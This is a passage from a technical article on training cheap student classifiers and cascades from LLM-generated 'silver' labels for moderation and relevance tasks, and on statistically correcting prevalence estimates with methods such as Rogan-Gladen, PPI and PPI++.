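The average error was close to zero at every level of popularity, so the model's labels measure average quality about as well on rare searches as on common ones. But errors on individual searches were more than twice as widely spread for the rarest group as for the most popular. The correlation still rises as searches get rarer, probably because results for popular searches are nearly all good, so small errors are enough to change their order. The spread matters more than the average for a moderation team that acts on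 each label separately.

The correlation varied more with language than with how popular a search was. Overall, it was 0.82 in the US but only about 0.61 in Germany and 0.62 in France, and most of the training examples were in English. For the most popular French searches, it was 0.37. Pinterest also kept human labels for experiments that change its ranking model, to avoid possible bias.

The URL and Pinterest studies are compatible if popularity matters mainly when the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Pinterest's model was given each result's title, description and image caption, and it had learned the company's own rating scale. Sophos's models were given only the URL, and they did badly on unseen sites. The tasks differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but a team can test it cheaply by labelling the same obscure pages with and without their text.

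### Where a label adds most

Silver labels can be more useful on obscure items, even if they are somewhat worse there. Apple's App Store ranks search results using clicks, downloads and judgements of how well an app's description fits the search. Human judges can supply only a limited number of these. Christakopoulou, Velaga and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Search Relevance*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the human judgements and used it to produce millions more. The model's F-score against held-out human labels was 0.80, compared with 0.38 for a model ten times larger that had not been fine-tuned.

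Apple added the new labels to the ranking system's training data and tested the result on live App Store searches worldwide. The share of search sessions that led to a download rose by 0.24%, a large gain for a mature system, and it rose in 89% of the App Store's national storefronts. The gain was largest for rare searches. Apple knows from millions of clicks which apps people want when they type a common search, but for a rare one it has very little data besides the new labels.

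This counts against labelling only popular items, though it isn't a direct test because Apple didn't compare its system with one trained only on labels for popular searches. A poor search result also does far less harm than dangerous medical advice. The reasoning still applies to moderation, because readers report popular pages and journalists write about them, while a silver label may be the only check an obscure page ever gets.

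YouTube divides the work between an LLM and student classifiers, as described in *LLM-Powered Nuanced Video Attribute Annotation for Enhanced Recommendations* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Gemini labels between 100,000 and a million videos a day for qualities such as whether they feel "calming". Videos that are new, trending or likely to have a large effect get priority. Student classifiers trained on these labels, which the team calls its "Silver Set", label the rest, around 10 million videos a day. Long and colleagues report only a minor loss of quality but give no figures.

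The Sophos results suggest that this arrangement is risky if the silver labels cover mostly popular items, because the student then has to classify obscure items after learning from popular ones. BERTiny gained almost nine percentage points when its training labels came from the long tail instead. On the invented platform, a second $1,000 would pay for LLM labels on 100,000 random long-tail pages. If dangerous advice is equally common everywhere, about 1,000 of those pages are dangerous and the labeller would find 900 of them. The student would then have examples of the pages it has to classify, and the platform would have its first evidence on whether dangerous advice is more common on pages few people view.

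## Cheap classifiers for the remaining items

With silver labels on 100,000 random long-tail pages, the platform could train a student classifier and have it label the remaining 9.8 million pages for about $98. Most students are small relatives of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They read a text and return a probability p that it belongs to a category, such as "dangerous", instead of writing an answer. Training adjusts the student to lower its cross-entropy loss on each page,

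loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

where q is the silver label. A *hard label* sets q to 1 for dangerous and 0 for harmless. A *soft label* uses the labeller's probability instead, such as the 0.75 that the aspirin page got when four attempts were averaged. The loss is lowest when p equals q, so a hard label pushes the student towards certainty even on pages where the labeller was in doubt. Soft labels preserve the doubt, but they help only if the labeller's probabilities mean something, and many LLMs give 0.9 or more to labels that are often wrong.

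Rare categories need more care. On the 100,000 random pages, the labeller marks 2,880 as dangerous, so a student that marked nothing would match 97% of its training labels. Teams usually respond by giving the rare class more weight or by training on equal numbers of both classes. Either method inflates the student's probabilities, which a team can correct by rescaling the odds, p / (1 − p):

corrected odds = student's odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π_t / (1 − π_t)],

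where π_t is the category's share of the training data and π its share in the world. Suppose a student trained on an even split gives a page a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. The labeller marks 2.88% of pages in the world, so the corrected probability that it would mark this one is only about 0.21. The formula assumes that the training pages in each class resemble the pages in that class elsewhere.

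Balancing the classes doesn't correct wrong labels. More than two-thirds of the pages marked dangerous are harmless, so most of the student's dangerous examples are mislabelled. If experts checked all the marked pages, they would find 900 dangerous ones, compared with about 29 if they spent the same money labelling 2,880 random pages. Checking the marked pages is a good way to add gold labels to the training data, although the 100 dangerous pages that the labeller missed would stay in the harmless class.

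A cheaper option is *confidence filtering*, which drops every label below a confidence threshold. This removes some errors, but also many borderline pages that could have helped the student model learn the decision boundary.

A team can also give gold labels more weight than silver ones in training. If it has 2,000 gold labels and 100,000 silver ones, giving each gold label a weight of 50 gives the two sets equal total weight. Alternatively, the team can train the classifier on silver labels first and then briefly on gold, which moves it towards the experts' definition where the LLM's differs.

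### Two accuracy scores for two models

Dunivin (2026) used silver labels in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* to find out which language models scientists work with. A dictionary search of 21 million articles found 3.6 million possible model names, but a match didn't necessarily mean that the paper used a model. "Solar" is the name of a language model but usually refers to the sun, and a paper can mention a model without using it.

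For each problem, a researcher labelled 150 passages by hand, and the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 1,500. SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, trained on DeepSeek's labels and then classified passages across the whole collection. The table gives each model's accuracy against the labels it was supposed to reproduce.

| Question | DeepSeek against gold labels | SciBERT against DeepSeek's labels |
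|---|---|---|
| Does the name refer to the language model? | 95.3% | 92.1% |
| Did the paper's authors use it? | 91.6% | 89% |

Dunivin took several precautions that make the SciBERT column more informative. Dunivin replaced the name of the model in question with a placeholder, so SciBERT had to learn from the surrounding words rather than from the popularity of a model such as GPT. In the second task, which had several passages per paper, Dunivin kept all passages from a paper together in either the training or the test data. Dunivin also chose many difficult passages for the first task, including some with no other sign that the paper was about AI.

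The 89% is only slightly better than the 86% scored by a simple model based on word counts. Always answering "yes" would have scored 74%, because DeepSeek had labelled 74% of the passages in that sample as uses.

A third student classifier removed statements in which authors disclose that they used AI to polish their prose. Its training labels came from section headings instead of an LLM. Wrongly removing real research uses was the worse error, so Dunivin raised the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.95. At that threshold, the classifier still identified 94.7% of the passages under disclosure headings and wrongly flagged only 3 of 4,757 clear research uses.

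Dunivin keeps the table's two columns separate because the second measures only how well SciBERT reproduces DeepSeek's labels. Together, the columns limit the possible range of SciBERT's accuracy against human judgement, but neither measures it.

### Why agreement is not correctness

The invented platform's labeller is 97.9% accurate, so its error rate e is 2.1%. Suppose a student agrees with it on 95% of pages, which makes the rate of disagreement d 5%. Let o be the share of pages on which the labeller is wrong and the student disagrees with it. With only two labels, the student must be right on those pages. It is wrong when it repeats one of the labeller's mistakes (e − o) or departs from a correct label (d − o), so

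student's error rate = (e − o) + (d − o) = e + d − 2o.

The overlap o can't be below zero or above the smaller of e and d. Therefore

|d − e| ≤ student's error rate ≤ e + d.

This student's error rate is between 2.9% and 7.1%, so its accuracy is between 92.9% and 97.1%. Its accuracy is highest if it disagrees with the labeller on every page the labeller got wrong, and lowest if it copies all of the labeller's mistakes and adds its own. If its disagreements were independent of the labeller's mistakes, its accuracy would be about 93.1%. The same limits hold for tasks with more than two labels.

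With Dunivin's figures, the formula gives a range of 87.4% to 96.8% for SciBERT's accuracy on the first question and 80.6% to 97.4% on the second. These ranges are valid only if both scores would hold on the same passages, and DeepSeek's accuracy is known only to within a few points because it was measured on 150 gold passages.

Where a student's accuracy falls in its range depends mostly on the kind of mistakes in its training labels. Random errors on similar pages partly cancel out, so the student can learn the general pattern and become more accurate than its labels. But if the labeller misreads every page of a certain kind, the student learns to make the same mistake.

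Experts can find out cheaply by judging a random sample of the pages on which the two disagree. If the student is right on a share r of them, then o = rd, and

student's accuracy = labeller's accuracy + d(2r − 1).

The student is more accurate than the labeller only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. Suppose experts judge 200 disputed pages, for $1,000, and side with the student on 30%. The student's estimated accuracy is then 97.9% − 5% × (0.7 − 0.3) = 95.9%, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points if the labeller's accuracy is known exactly.

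A student that marks nothing would score higher than this one on both measures, since it would agree with the labeller on 97.1% of pages and be right on 99%. A team therefore also has to measure the student's recall on a golden set. For example, *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* (2026), the protocol for a study of pain in patients' notes, describes a plan to compare both the LLM labeller and the small student with experts' annotations.

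### What silver training costs in quality

The most direct way to measure how much silver labels reduce a classifier's performance is to train the same student model once on gold labels and once on silver labels for the same texts. Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) did this for cyberbullying in *Synthetic vs. Gold*. Their industry partner wanted a detector that could run on children's phones, which rules out a large LLM. They used 2,192 messages from WhatsApp groups in which schoolchildren had role-played bullies, victims and supporters. Experts had labelled 30% of the messages harmful.

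The researchers trained BERT on the experts' labels, then on three LLMs' labels for the same messages, and finally on conversations that LLMs had written. They repeated each training run dozens of times and tested every version on the same 439 gold-labelled messages.

| Training data | Student's accuracy | Labeller's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 81.5% | n/a |
| Silver labels from Llama 3.3 | 79.1% | 80.4% |
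| Silver labels from GPT-4o | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| Silver labels from Grok 2 | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Synthetic messages from Llama | 75.8% | n/a |
| Synthetic messages from GPT-4o | 70.4% | n/a |
| Synthetic messages from Grok 2 | 54.2% | n/a |

Labeling every message harmless would score 69.7%, so the student learned almost nothing from GPT-4o's synthetic messages, and Grok's made it worse. Students trained on the best silver labels scored 2.4 points lower than those trained on gold labels. Students trained on half of the gold data scored 79.4%, so for this task a full set of Llama's labels was about as useful as half as many expert labels.

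GPT-4o was the most accurate labeller, but the BERT classifier trained on its labels was not the best. BERT may have learned GPT-4o's mistakes more easily. Showing BERT the harmful examples more often helped more with GPT-4o's labels than with Llama's, which suggests that class balance also played a part. However, the gap between the two classifiers is only about five messages in a test set of 439, and repeating the training doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from such a small test set.

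How the researchers handled messages for which Llama returned no usable label mattered almost as much as which LLM they chose. The student scored 79.1% when they dropped those messages and 77.6% when they counted them as harmless. Treating a refusal or a garbled answer as "no violation" in a moderation pipeline is the same mistake.

The accuracy lost by training on silver labels varies much more from task to task in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025). They trained RoBERTa, an improved BERT, on labels from two small LLMs, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy with gold labels, with labels from the 7-billion-parameter model, and with two methods of repairing those labels.

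| Task | Gold | Silver | Uncertain labels replaced | Unstable labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Types of product | 96.3% | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| Political positions in manifestos | 83.6% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 91.1% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

Silver labels lowered scores by less than a point on film reviews and by 12 points on manifestos. Scores fell most on rare classes. On hate speech, the average F-score across classes, which counts rare and common classes equally, fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Lu and Smith examined the errors by hand and found that the LLM and the student both did poorly on the rare classes.

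Lu and Smith explain why more silver labels eventually stop helping by dividing the student's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)].

P is the true probabilities of the labels given the text, P_S is the labeller's probabilities, and P̂ is the student's. The first term measures how far the labeller is from the truth, and it stays the same however many texts the labeller labels. The second measures how far the student is from the labeller, and it shrinks as the training data grows. In the experiments, students trained on silver labels stopped improving earlier than those trained on gold.

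Retraining also changed individual decisions. Across five training runs on the manifestos, students trained on gold labels gave 82% of texts the same label every time, compared with 30% for students trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's labels. On a platform, whether a post stays up might then depend on which training run produced the classifier.

The first repair method ranks the labels by entropy,

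H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

which is highest when the LLM spreads its probability evenly over the labels y. Lu and Smith replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25% with gold. The second method prompts the LLM several times with different examples and replaces every label that changes. Their summary is that the two methods recovered only 60–75% of the gap to gold. The individual results vary more than this. Replacing unstable labels recovered between 57% and 84% of the lost accuracy, but replacing uncertain ones lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. The likely reason is that the LLM was often confident when it was wrong, so ranking by entropy left its worst mistakes in place.

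Both methods also add expert labels, so some of the improvement may come simply from the extra gold labels. A fairer test would compare them with the same number of gold labels on randomly chosen texts. The two LLMs were also small even for 2025, and Lu and Smith expect the problem to shrink as labellers improve.

### A clinical test with stronger labellers

Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in a hospital study with much newer labellers, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*. They worked on radiology reports, where alert systems that search for words such as "fracture" also flag "no fracture". The classifier has to remove these false alarms but keep statements like "infarct cannot be excluded", which leave a dangerous diagnosis open.

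Weng and colleagues asked each of three LLMs to delete every phrase in a report that negated a finding or was speculative without indicating one. Software then compared the shortened report with the original, and the deleted words became the silver labels. The researchers trained 1,260 small models on human or LLM labels, using between 42 and 4,200 reports, and tested them on 1,200 reports with human labels.

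Students trained on human labels had F-scores 0.042 higher than those trained on silver labels when there was little training data, and 0.022 higher when there was more. The best students reached 0.982 to 0.985. Again, students performed about equally well whichever model labelled their training data, even though GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974, Gemma 4 scored 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950 when they processed the reports directly.

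The comparison may slightly favour the human labels, because one annotator originally labelled all 6,000 reports. A student model trained on those labels could learn the annotator's personal habits that also appear in the test set, while one trained on an LLM's labels could not. This effect is probably small, since a second doctor checked 1,000 of the reports and had a kappa of 0.957 with the first.

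GPT-5.3 Chat cost 1.8 cents a report, or about $76 for the full training set. Weng and colleagues calculate that, including the time spent writing the prompt, it was cheaper than any expert paid more than $1.50 an hour. Silver labels therefore make sense here if a loss of about 0.02 in F-score is acceptable. For an alert about a torn aorta, the hospital would also need to know how many of the extra errors are missed findings.

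### Students that mark too much

Classifiers trained on balanced data can perform very badly on the natural mix of cases. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, Smith, Ho and Laux (2026) trained four classifiers to detect psychological themes in songs, such as a narrator who seeks recognition. The silver labels were those an LLM gave in at least two of its runs. They trained each classifier on 800 examples from a balanced set.

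On a balanced test of silver labels, the recognition classifier was right 68.5% of the time. The researchers then ran it on 1,572 songs with human-validated labels, of which 14% were about seeking recognition. It found 89% of these, but its precision was only 21%. These figures imply that it marked about 940 songs, or 60% of the total, though only 220 belonged to the category.

The classifier could still tell the two kinds of song apart almost as well as before. The average of its accuracy on true cases and its accuracy on non-cases was about 67%, close to the 68.5% on the balanced test. Its threshold was much too low for the new data, and a higher one would have removed many of the false alarms but reduced recall somewhat.

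Balanced training alone doesn't explain the failure, because the self-esteem classifier also trained on balanced data and marked about 34% of songs when the true share was 32%. The LLMs' labels were also most consistent on self-esteem, both between runs and between models. On the other themes, the silver labels may have followed a looser definition than the human labels. A team can detect either problem by comparing the share of items a student classifier marks with the share of true cases in a random gold sample.

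### When the policy changes

A student learns one policy from its examples, so when the policy changes, the team has to relabel the training data and retrain the student. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model, to avoid this. CoPE reads the policy together with the post, and its training data includes policies that contradict each other so that it can't memorise one of them. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that it matched or beat the frontier models of 2025 in seven areas of harm, including hate speech and drug sales.

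CoPE runs on a single consumer graphics card, but it is about 80 times the size of BERT. It takes up to 200 milliseconds per item on a data-centre processor, and Chakrabarti and colleagues write that filtering posts in real time requires an answer within 100 milliseconds. A platform could use such a model as a labeller or a middle tier, and have a conventional student model classify most of its traffic.

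### Cascades and their cost

In a cascade, the student labels only the pages on which its confidence is above a threshold ρ, and the LLM labels the rest. The LLM may in turn pass its doubtful cases to experts. If the three tiers charge c₁, c₂ and c₃ per page, and the first two decide shares q₁ and q₂ of the pages that reach them, the expected cost per page is

C = c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)c₃.

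Suppose the platform's student decides 90% of pages and the LLM decides 99% of what it receives. The cost per page is 0.001 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.601 cents, or $60,100 for all 10 million pages. Experts see one page in a thousand but account for $50,000 of the total, so the LLM's threshold affects the budget far more than the student's does. Without the expert tier, the cascade would cost $10,100, compared with $100,000 for using the LLM on everything.

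Lowering ρ saves money but lets through more of the student's mistakes. Choosing the lowest threshold above which the student meets the accuracy target on a labeled sample is unreliable when the sample is small and there are many candidates, because some thresholds will meet the target by luck. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) cites earlier methods whose precision was often below 65% when the user had asked for 90%.

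### BARGAIN's guarantee

Zeighami and colleagues' own method, BARGAIN, finds a threshold with a guarantee. The user chooses a target T and an acceptable probability of failure δ, and the method ensures that

P(agreement with the large model ≥ T) ≥ 1 − δ.

BARGAIN starts with a high threshold and samples items on which the small model's confidence is above it. The large model labels each sampled item, and a statistical test checks for strong evidence that the two models agree often enough. If the test passes, BARGAIN lowers the threshold and repeats the process. When further sampling no longer looks worthwhile, it uses the last threshold that passed. Items below that threshold go to the large model, so their labels match the large model's by definition.

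The test resembles a series of bets. Let X_i be 1 if the two models agree on item i and 0 if they don't. A gambler starts with $1, and after n items has

K = [1 + λ₁(X₁ − T)] × … × [1 + λ_n(X_n − T)],

where λ_i is the size of each bet. With a target of 90% and every λ equal to 1, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.1 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate of agreement is 90% or less, the game is at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. Reaching 1/δ dollars is therefore good evidence that agreement is above the target.

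In this simplified version, either 25 agreements in a row or 49 agreements and one disagreement are enough. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, it would take 116 agreements in a row, because the inequality doesn't account for how little the results vary. BARGAIN sets the size of each bet from the variance of the earlier results. The limit on the gambler's chances holds however often someone checks the total, so the method can stop sampling as soon as a threshold passes.

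BARGAIN can also test many thresholds without dividing the allowed error probability, δ, among them. It tests them in order and stops at the first failure, so it can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes by mistake. The chance of that is at most δ.

In tests on eight datasets, BARGAIN saved up to 86% more calls to the large model than SUPG, the leading earlier method. In some cases, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the user had allowed a 10% failure rate. hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, a summary of a talk by Shankar, recommends a sample of about 500 records. It also describes a successor, Task Cascades, which gives the cheap model simpler questions or only the relevant parts of a document and reduces costs by a further 48.5% on average.

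The guarantee covers agreement with the large model, not with people, as noted on hamel.dev. If a cascade on the invented platform agrees with the 97.9%-accurate labeller on exactly 95% of pages, its accuracy could be as low as 92.9% under the bounds derived earlier. The test would work equally well with experts in place of the large model. Expert labels for 500 pages would cost $2,500, and the guarantee would then cover the student's correctness above the threshold, but not the pages below it, which the LLM would still label.

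An agreement target is also too easy to meet when cases are rare, since a student that marks nothing agrees with the labeller on 97.1% of pages. One version of BARGAIN sets a separate threshold for each label the student predicts, so that many easy "harmless" labels can't make up for poor "dangerous" ones. Other versions guarantee precision or recall.

Recall is the hardest to guarantee. A random sample of 500 pages would contain about five dangerous ones, and a student that found all five could still have a true recall of only 55%. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when cases are few, no method can guarantee recall on every possible dataset and still be useful. Their practical version looks for the range of scores where cases are reasonably common and ignores everything below it, so the guarantee can fail if many cases are scattered thinly among the low scores. This could happen on a moderation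 platform when a new kind of dangerous advice appears and the student gives it low scores.

### A cascade with 150 million labels

Walmart uses a cascade to rate how well adverts on its shopping site fit customers' searches, on a five-label scale from "embarrassing" to "excellent". Three trained annotators had been producing about 3,000 labels a day at 50 cents each. Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoRelAnnotator* that the cascade has produced more than 150 million labels since 2024, mostly as training data for other models, and has cut the usual wait from five days to between one and three hours.

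The team fine-tuned three models of increasing size on 1.2 million labelled pairs of searches and products. To classify a pair, they start with the smallest model and move to the next larger one if the model's confidence is below its threshold. If none of the three reaches its threshold, a vote among them decides the label.

| Which model decides | Threshold | Share of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
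| Cross-Encoder (184 million parameters) | 0.85 | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 0.80 | 12.5% | 86.8% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 0.75 | 5.9% | 84.5% |
| Vote of all three | n/a | 7.1% | 79.2% |

Overall accuracy is 89.1%, about the same as the agreement between human annotators (89%) and the accuracy of the largest model on its own (88.9%). The larger models score lower in the table because they receive only the pairs that were difficult for the smaller ones.

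Rokon and colleagues report using about 50% less computation than running the largest model on everything. Their published processing times and traffic shares imply a saving closer to 78%, so the 50% figure may account for overhead that those times leave out.

Nearly all of the accuracy came from fine-tuning. Without it, GPT-4 was right on only 68% of pairs, though that model is now several generations old. The models were overconfident about the two extreme labels and underconfident about the three in the middle, so the team adjusted the confidence scores separately for each label. This raised the cascade's accuracy slightly, from 88.5% with a single adjustment for all labels to 89.1%. The adjustments go out of date, so the team recalculates them every three months from a recent sample of 50,000 pairs. Small changes in input format reduced accuracy by 10 to 15%.

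A general weakness of cascades is that no larger model checks the pairs the smallest model is confident about. The table shows that the smallest model here, the Cross-Encoder, is wrong on 8.8% of the pairs it decides, and these errors make up about three-fifths of the cascade's total. They matter little when the result is an irrelevant shoe advert. A platform that used the same design for dangerous advice would have to send experts a random share of the confident decisions, as well as the hardest 7%, which this cascade settles by a vote.

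### From image matching to experts at Google

Google's system matches image adverts to written descriptions of a policy. Its first tier needs no student classifier, and it ends with human experts. Luo and colleagues call a description "in-scope" if the policy covers it and "out-of-scope" if it doesn't, and software finds the descriptions closest to each new image.

The first decision depends on a margin. With a margin of five, for example, the system marks an image as a violation if it matches eight in-scope descriptions and two out-of-scope ones, and passes it as compliant if the numbers are reversed. An image that matches six of one kind and four of the other goes to the next tier, a fine-tuned LLM.

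The descriptions need testing, just as a labeller's prompt does. Experts look at the images each description retrieves and decide whether the description is in or out of the policy's scope. The system then compares the descriptions with images that already have reliable labels, and removes any in-scope description that often matches harmless images and any out-of-scope description that often matches violations. When a policy changes, the team can edit the descriptions without relabelling a training set.

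Results also depend on the model used to compare images. In the earlier Google system that labelled one advert per cluster, Qiao and colleagues found that representations linking images with text worked better than those based on a single medium.

The margin isn't a calibrated probability, but the team could have experts label a random sample of the automatic decisions to measure how often they are right at each margin. The team would also need to sample images that match no description, since Luo and colleagues send an image to the LLM only if it matches some of the descriptions. A new tobacco product that looks like a pen and that nobody has described yet might never reach the LLM or the experts.

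## Measuring with silver labels and correcting the result

A platform usually also wants to know what share of pages contain dangerous advice and whether that share is growing. It can correct its estimate of the share without knowing which individual labels are wrong. Labelling more pages does not remove the need for this correction.

Suppose the invented platform runs its labeller on a random sample of N pages. The labeller would mark a share p = 2.88% of all pages on the platform, so the standard error of the share it marks in the sample is √(p(1 − p) / N). With 10,000 pages, a 95% confidence interval typically runs from about 2.6% to 3.2%. With a million, it runs from about 2.85% to 2.91%. Both intervals miss the true prevalence of 1%, and the larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

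The gap between p and the true prevalence π is the estimate's *bias*, which doesn't depend on N:

p − π = (1 − π)f − π(1 − s) = 0.0198 − 0.001 = 0.0188.

False alarms add 1.98 points and missed pages subtract 0.1. These errors cancel out when prevalence is f / (f + 1 − s), which is about 17% here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected share is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. For rare harms, it will usually be too high.

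The marked share also understates trends. If prevalence doubled to 2%, the marked share would rise from 2.88% to 3.76%, an increase of only 31%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of error. The labeller marks a share s of dangerous pages and a share f of harmless ones, so

p = πs + (1 − π)f = f + π(s − f).

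Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

The answer is exact because the example supplies s and f. A real team has to estimate them from gold labels, and at low prevalence a small error in f greatly distorts the corrected prevalence. Suppose experts identify 500 harmless pages and count how many the labeller marked. The average count would be 10. A count of 7 gives a corrected prevalence of 1.7%, and a count of 13 gives 0.3%. If the count is 15 or more, which happens about 8% of the time, the corrected prevalence is below zero.

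Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and dangerous pages with gold labels:

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

With m₀ = 500, the middle term alone gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points on an estimate of 1%. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 harmless pages with gold labels and cost $124,000. Estimating sensitivity from only 100 dangerous pages contributes a standard error of just 0.03 points.

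A balanced golden set is therefore a poor choice for this purpose. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, perhaps 10 items of each kind, and using the results to divide the remaining budget. Minimising the formula above for the invented platform gives about 46 harmless pages for each dangerous one. With 1,000 gold labels, the standard error is 0.51 points for this split and 0.70 for an even split.

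Corrections based on too few gold labels have failed in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For films, the judge's error rate on non-existent items was estimated from three gold labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the labeller marked no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, so p was zero and the formula couldn't return a positive number.

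*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable when s − f is close to zero, because it divides by this difference. Pinterest reports the same difference, called informedness, for its labellers.

A confidence interval for a corrected result should include the uncertainty in the labeller's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which counts how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, does this by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resamples the papers, draws new values for the labeller's sensitivity (61 of 70 in the gold set) and its accuracy on dissimilar pairs (91 of 94), and recalculates the corrected result. The interval is the middle 95% of these results.

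With this method, the gold set needn't have the same share of cases as the platform. If s and f are the same in both, a gold set with 37% dangerous pages still gives the right answer. That assumption is doubtful when the gold set consists of difficult items. On Bluesky, Gemini 3.5 wrongly marked about 1.5% of harmless posts in a random sample but 11% of those that resembled known violations. Correcting the random sample with the error rates from the look-alikes gives a prevalence of about −10%, whereas the annotators had found 2.7%.

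### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method (PPI for short) that doesn't need separate error rates. It takes the average silver label over many items and adds the average difference between gold and silver on a random gold sample:

estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − ŷ_j),

where ŷ is a silver label, y a gold label, N the number of items with silver labels only and n the number with both. The difference on the gold sample estimates the labeller's bias, and adding it removes that bias on average. The two samples are independent, so the variances add:

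variance = σ²(ŷ)/N + σ²(y − ŷ)/n.

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Survey statisticians have long called the formula the *difference estimator*, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

Suppose the platform pays $10,000 for gold labels on 2,000 random pages, and experts find 20 dangerous ones. The labeller had marked 58 pages as dangerous: 18 of those 20 and 40 harmless ones. The average difference between the gold and silver labels is (20 − 58)/2,000, or −1.9 points, so the estimate is 2.88% − 1.9% = 0.98%. Its standard error is 0.32 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.35% to 1.6%.

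But the experts' labels alone already give an estimate of 1%, with a standard error of 0.22 points. Here PPI has made the result less precise, because the labeller's 42 mistakes in the gold sample are a noisier count than the 20 dangerous pages. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the condition for PPI to help when N is large:

variance of ŷ < 2 × covariance of y and ŷ.

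On the invented platform, the left side of the test is 0.028 and the right side is 0.017. The labeller is 97.9% accurate but fails the test because most of the items it flags are false alarms.

A later version, PPI++, fixes this by giving the silver labels a weight λ:

estimate = average gold label + λ × (average silver label over N items − average silver label in the gold sample).

If the gold sample happens to contain too many marked pages, it probably contains too many dangerous ones too, and the second term lowers the estimate. A λ of 0 ignores the silver labels, and a λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value here is about 0.31. The table compares the methods on the invented platform, assuming enough silver labels that their sampling error is negligible.

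| Method | Standard error with 2,000 random gold labels | Gold labels needed for ±0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.36 points | 25,200 |
| PPI | 0.32 points | 19,600 |
| Gold labels alone | 0.22 points | 9,500 |
| PPI++ | 0.19 points | 6,900 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The gain in this example is modest, but to match PPI++ without silver labels, the platform would need over 700 more expert labels, costing about $3,700, while 100,000 silver labels cost $1,000.

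With few gold labels, even PPI++ can do worse than gold alone, because the team has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ helps only if the correlation between gold and silver labels is high enough for the number of gold labels, n. For bell-shaped data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 gold labels. Yes-or-no labels for rare harms are far from bell-shaped, so this threshold is only a rough guide for them.

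### What makes the correction valid

PPI requires no assumption about the labeller's accuracy, but it needs a gold sample drawn at random from the population of interest. Using a golden set with 37% dangerous pages instead would badly distort the estimate. The labeller marks 34.6% of that set, so the correction would add 2.4 points and give a prevalence of 5.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the share of cases changes. PPI can handle error rates that differ between kinds of page, as long as the random sample contains those kinds in their usual proportions.

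If experts label only the pages whose owners appealed, no method, including using the gold labels alone, will give a reliable answer for the rest. Song and colleagues found this in tests where the chance of having a label depended on the value they were trying to measure.

The labeller also mustn't have learned from the gold sample. A prompt revised on those 2,000 pages will make fewer errors there than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping", and found that it made intervals too narrow in an analysis of house prices. A team with few gold labels can divide them into several parts and compute the correction on each part using a labeller tuned only on the others.

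Missing silver labels need the same treatment in both samples. If the labeller refuses some pages, the team can count them as "not marked", and the gold labels will correct the resulting bias. If the team drops those pages, it measures prevalence only among the pages that the labeller did not refuse.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, relax the requirement for a simple random sample. In their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), a team may send some items to experts more often than others if it knows each item's chance of selection and none of the chances is zero. It then replaces every label with

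ỹ_i = g_i + (R_i / a_i)(y_i − g_i).

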